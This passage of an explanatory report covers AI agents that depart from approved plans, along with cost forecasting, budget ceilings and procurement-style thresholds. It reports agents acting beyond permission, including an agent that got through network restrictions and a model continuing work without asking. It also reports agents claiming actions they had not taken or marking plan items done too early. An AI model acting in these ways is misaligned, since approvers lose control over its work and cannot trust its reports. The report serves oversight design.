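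A run's score is the cube root of the product of three measures: the share of planned phases that appear, the share that appear in the right order, and how far the run keeps to planned phases. An agent that finds the code, fixes it and stops covers two of the four planned phases in order and adds no unplanned ones, so it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.63.

Compliance with the plan varied a good deal between models. Devstral-small mostly kept to the planned order, while GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy problems. Both models ran the project's existing tests without being told to. These tests were often useful, but they used tokens, and nobody had approved them. When the researchers repeated the plan every five steps, all four models solved more problems, but compliance clearly improved only for DeepSeek-V3.

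Some departures from the plan helped. Under the standard plan, agents sometimes wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing the code to satisfy it. Without a plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug. Each model solved between 11 and 34 problems without the plan that it failed to solve with it, though only 4 to 16 of these held up when the researchers allowed for random variation. Every model solved fewer problems overall without the plan. Liu and colleagues conclude that compliance is useful as a signal but does not make a good target.

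Small changes to a plan can also have large effects. When the researchers removed the reproduction step, DeepSeek-R1 began to produce malformed commands, in 349 of its runs. A revision that looks minor to the approver may therefore cost more than the request suggests. The four models are well behind the current frontier. The study shows that agents depart from plans, but not how much this adds to a bill, because the plans had no prices attached.

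Some users complain that agents depart from plans they had approved. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 reports of agents handling delegated work badly. Of these, 763, or 11.5 percent, described a departure from the expected course, such as an agreed plan. One user reported approving a plan and then watching the agent quietly do something else. Another 498 reports described work outside the task, and 1,017 described agents that kept running without making progress.

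These counts don't measure how common the failures are, because people post about whatever annoys or surprises them. Mittal and colleagues tested this by showing scenarios to 73 experienced users and asking which failures they had encountered. The ranking of failures in the survey was almost uncorrelated with the ranking on Reddit (0.03). Participants also tended to rate the failures they considered most serious as the hardest to notice.

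OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after internal tests, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The model could continue a task without asking permission, sometimes by using outside tools, and it had become less reliable at explaining what it had done. In such a case, an approver would receive no request for the change and could not count on the final report to reveal it. The model had also become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within permission.

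Later releases suggest that OpenAI considers the problem manageable. Based on its own tests, OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model released in October, is more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to be honest about what blocked it (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after holding back the earlier version (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

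Engineers who study business processes use a method called conformance checking to find unreported deviations. Software compares the log of what happened with the sequence that should have happened and lists the differences. For an AI plan, it could flag a new feature, a skipped check or a change of model. The log has to come from the software that carries out the agent's actions, because the agent's own summary may be wrong.

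### How people answer requests

An open request to revise a plan protects the approver only if somebody considers it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of its permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic study found that experienced users let the agent act without prompts in more than 40 percent of sessions, about twice the share among new users.

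Most of these prompts concern a single command, and many deserve approval, so the 93 percent figure does not show that people would approve requests for more money as often. But someone who has already seen dozens of routine prompts that day may mistake a costly revision for another one. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene. A provider can reduce this risk by allowing small steps automatically and presenting any change in the total cost separately.

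The survey participants seemed to mind unnecessary requests less than most other failures. They rated an agent that asks when it should simply proceed 1.93 out of 5 for seriousness, compared with 4.24 for an agent that bypasses security controls. This suggests that users would tolerate some extra questions about cost, though occasional users may be less patient than these frequent users.

Survey participants who had experienced an agent's failure were more willing to keep delegating than those who had only imagined one. One discarded an agent's changes, redid the work by hand and still expected to delegate again. People who gave up on agents after a bad experience would not have joined the survey, so it probably overstates how forgiving users are. Still, if users react this mildly, a provider may lose little future work over a plan that grows after approval.

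A useful request would state how much the agent has spent, the new forecast for the whole job, and what somebody else would charge to finish it. Without the last figure, the approver can compare the additional 70 only with the original quote or the 60 already spent, and neither should affect the decision.

### Ceilings on growth

American law makes the Pentagon reconsider weapons programmes whose costs grow too much. Under the Nunn-McCurdy provisions in force when the Sentinel missile programme breached them in January 2024, a breach was significant if unit cost had grown by at least 15 percent over the current baseline or 30 percent over the original one, and critical if it had grown by at least 25 or 50 percent respectively. A programme in critical breach had to end unless the Secretary of Defense certified, among other things, that no cheaper alternative would be adequate.

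Congress added the original baseline in 2006, after the Pentagon had been resetting the current one, which removed past growth from the comparison. Likewise, an AI plan approved at 70 that grows by 10 percent with each revision reaches 77, 85, 93, 103 and 113. No single revision exceeds 15 percent, so a 15 percent test against the latest figure never triggers. Measured against the original 70, growth passes 30 percent at the third revision and 50 percent at the fifth.

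The test should apply to the forecast for the finished job. If it applied to spending, the agent in the example could use up 105 before anyone reconsidered. The forecast of 130 crosses the threshold when the agent has used only 60. The percentages would also need adjusting. Three of the ten similar jobs listed earlier exceeded their estimates by more than 50 percent, so a 50 percent threshold would interrupt about three in ten jobs even if every proposer were honest.

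Threshold rules force a decision about whether to continue a program, but they don't lower the cost of switching, and the program often continues. In July 2024, for example, the Pentagon certified Sentinel to continue at an estimated cost of about $141 billion, 81 percent above its earlier estimate.

Article 72 of the EU's 2014 procurement directive lets a buyer make small changes without a new competition if they total less than 10 percent of the contract's value for services, or 15 percent for construction. It allows changes of up to 50 percent where the buyer could not have foreseen the need, or where extra work has become necessary and bringing in another contractor would be impractical. The 50 percent limit applies to each change separately, but the directive forbids using successive changes to evade its rules.

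A fixed-price bidder that quotes 70 for work costing 100 needs another 30 to break even. A 50 percent cap on price increases allows it 35, which covers the shortfall, but a 10 percent cap allows only 7, which makes the low bid a loss. If the 50 percent cap applies to each change separately, two changes of 35 would double the price.

Caps deter construction firms from lowballing because bidders anticipate them. A cap will not change the quote of an AI proposer that underestimates by mistake, so the approver has to judge the cap by what happens once the work reaches it. In the example, refusing the extra 70 saves 20 if a rival can reuse the work, and costs 30 if the rival has to start again. An approver who expects high switching costs would do better with a threshold that prompts a fresh comparison than with a strict cap. A strict cap makes more sense for a provider that sells jobs at a fixed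 price and can adjust its quotes.

A new competition for the remaining work relies on estimates that may be wrong too. If the rival's bills usually come to 1.4 times its quotes, its quote of 50 implies a cost of 70, the same as the incumbent asked for. The incumbent's 70 may also be too low, so the approver should correct both figures before comparing them. The incumbent does have the advantage of forecasting partway through the job. An approver who switches at every request could pay several agents in turn to read the same files.

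### Reserves, limits and running forecasts

A reserve works best if the approver decides in advance what will release it, perhaps a milestone that passes its tests. In the earlier example, the reserve was 49 on top of a quote of 70, so the request for 70 more would exceed it and could not go through as routine. An agent that remembers earlier jobs might learn that this approver always releases the reserve, which would make the effective limit 119.

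A spending limit written into the agent's instructions is advisory, like the plans that Liu and colleagues studied. A binding limit belongs in the harness, Reid and colleagues' term for the software that turns a model's output into actions and can hold approval checkpoints. The model can't overspend if the harness stops sending its calls at the limit. The limit has to cover tokens, the fees of outside tools, and any helper agents that the first one starts. The harness must also be secure. In the incident that led OpenAI to pause work on its most capable models in September, an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions.

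A sudden stop can leave a program half changed. The approver could have the harness halt new work at 65 and keep the last 5 for restoring the files to a working state and writing the handover note. This also makes it easier to bring in somebody else.

Running forecasts can warn the approver before the agent reaches the limit. After every call, the forecaster built by Ouyang and colleagues adds what the agent has spent to a new prediction of what it will still spend. It made about 20 forecasts per programming job and took 33 milliseconds in total. In one code repair, a failed check raised the forecast for the whole job, and a successful workaround then lowered it.

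Such swings would sometimes set off an alarm tied to the central forecast when nothing was wrong. The forecaster's 90 percent range is more useful. On repeated jobs it narrowed from about 750,000 tokens at the start to 380,000 during the run, and by then it contained the true total about 91 percent of the time. An approver could look into the job when the top of the range crosses the threshold, and get a rival quote when the bottom does.

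Ouyang and colleagues also tested using the forecasts to decide which runs to stop. They replayed 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs under seven budgets and stopped those forecast to run over budget. This used 21.3 percent fewer tokens than a fixed budget, and just as many runs reached their recorded end. Reaching the end did not mean solving the problem, so some of the completed runs may have failed. A replay also can't show how an agent would respond to being cut off.

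The forecaster relies partly on how many plan items remain and how many calls have passed without progress. An agent that marked items done too early, whether by mistake or because training had rewarded it for keeping approval, could make its forecast look better. Mittal and colleagues counted 679 reports of agents claiming actions they had not taken, so the count of remaining items should depend on passing tests, not the agent's own checklist.
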